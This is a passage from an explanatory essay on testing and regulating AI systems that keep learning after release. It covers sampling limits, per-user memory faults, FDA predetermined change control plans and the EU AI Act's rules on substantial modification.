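Testing a sample of copies can show that failures are probably rare on average, but it gives almost no evidence about any particular copy. Suppose 100,000 people each have an assistant that keeps learning, and a developer picks 3,000 of the assistants at random and gives each one task. If none fails, the average failure rate is probably below 0.1%. But with an average that low, up to 100 of the assistants could still fail every time.

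Today's assistants with written memory are somewhere in between. All users of a version share the same weights, so the developer can find and repair faults in the weights centrally. The notes differ from user to user, and so do the faults they cause. If a hospital reported a bad answer, the developer might not be able to reproduce it without the hospital's notes.

### How regulators treat learning systems

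The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that reads scans. A manufacturer usually needs the agency's permission to sell a device and may need it again after a significant change. For AI that improves with new data, this could mean a new application for each improvement. Since 2022, the law has let the FDA approve certain changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*.

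The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their effects. Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, as long as the new version still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a separate set of images. The company could then release that version without a new application.

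A change outside the plan can still require a new application. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart to help manufacturers decide whether they need one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. A company whose software looks for fractures would almost certainly have to apply again if it wanted the software to look for tumours as well. According to Knobbe Martens, an intellectual property law firm, the FDA says its guidance documents don't create legally enforceable duties, but a manufacturer that ignores the recommendations risks having its plan rejected.

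The FDA's approach combines a drift bound with retesting. The regulator examines the procedure for making changes, and the manufacturer tests each new version against limits agreed beforehand. This works best when a device has a narrow purpose and somebody can measure its errors. Other countries may follow, since an international forum of regulators has finalised principles for such plans, as RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports. (RAPS is a professional society for people who work in regulation.)

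The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, takes a similar approach to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. The provider must assess whether a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a *substantial modification*. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

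The Act explicitly covers systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Providers must reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs will become inputs it later learns from. For example, a hiring system might reject most applicants from one town and then count the small number of successful employees from there against the next applicant. Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after sale.

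Barez writes that the Act and similar frameworks assume a clear line between development and deployment. These provisions show that the Act's drafters expected some systems to keep changing after deployment. But the provisions are little help with a general assistant, because its provider can't list in advance everything it might learn from millions of users. Many such assistants also fall outside the high-risk category unless somebody uses them for a purpose the Act lists.

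Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies and authorities therefore have little experience deciding when a learning system has changed enough to need a new assessment.

Regulators are still working out how to oversee generative AI in medicine. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposed approach as "competency-based", a term more often used in training doctors and nurses. In October, American and British officials were still discussing how to design suitable rules, according to RAPS's *FDA,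 MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.
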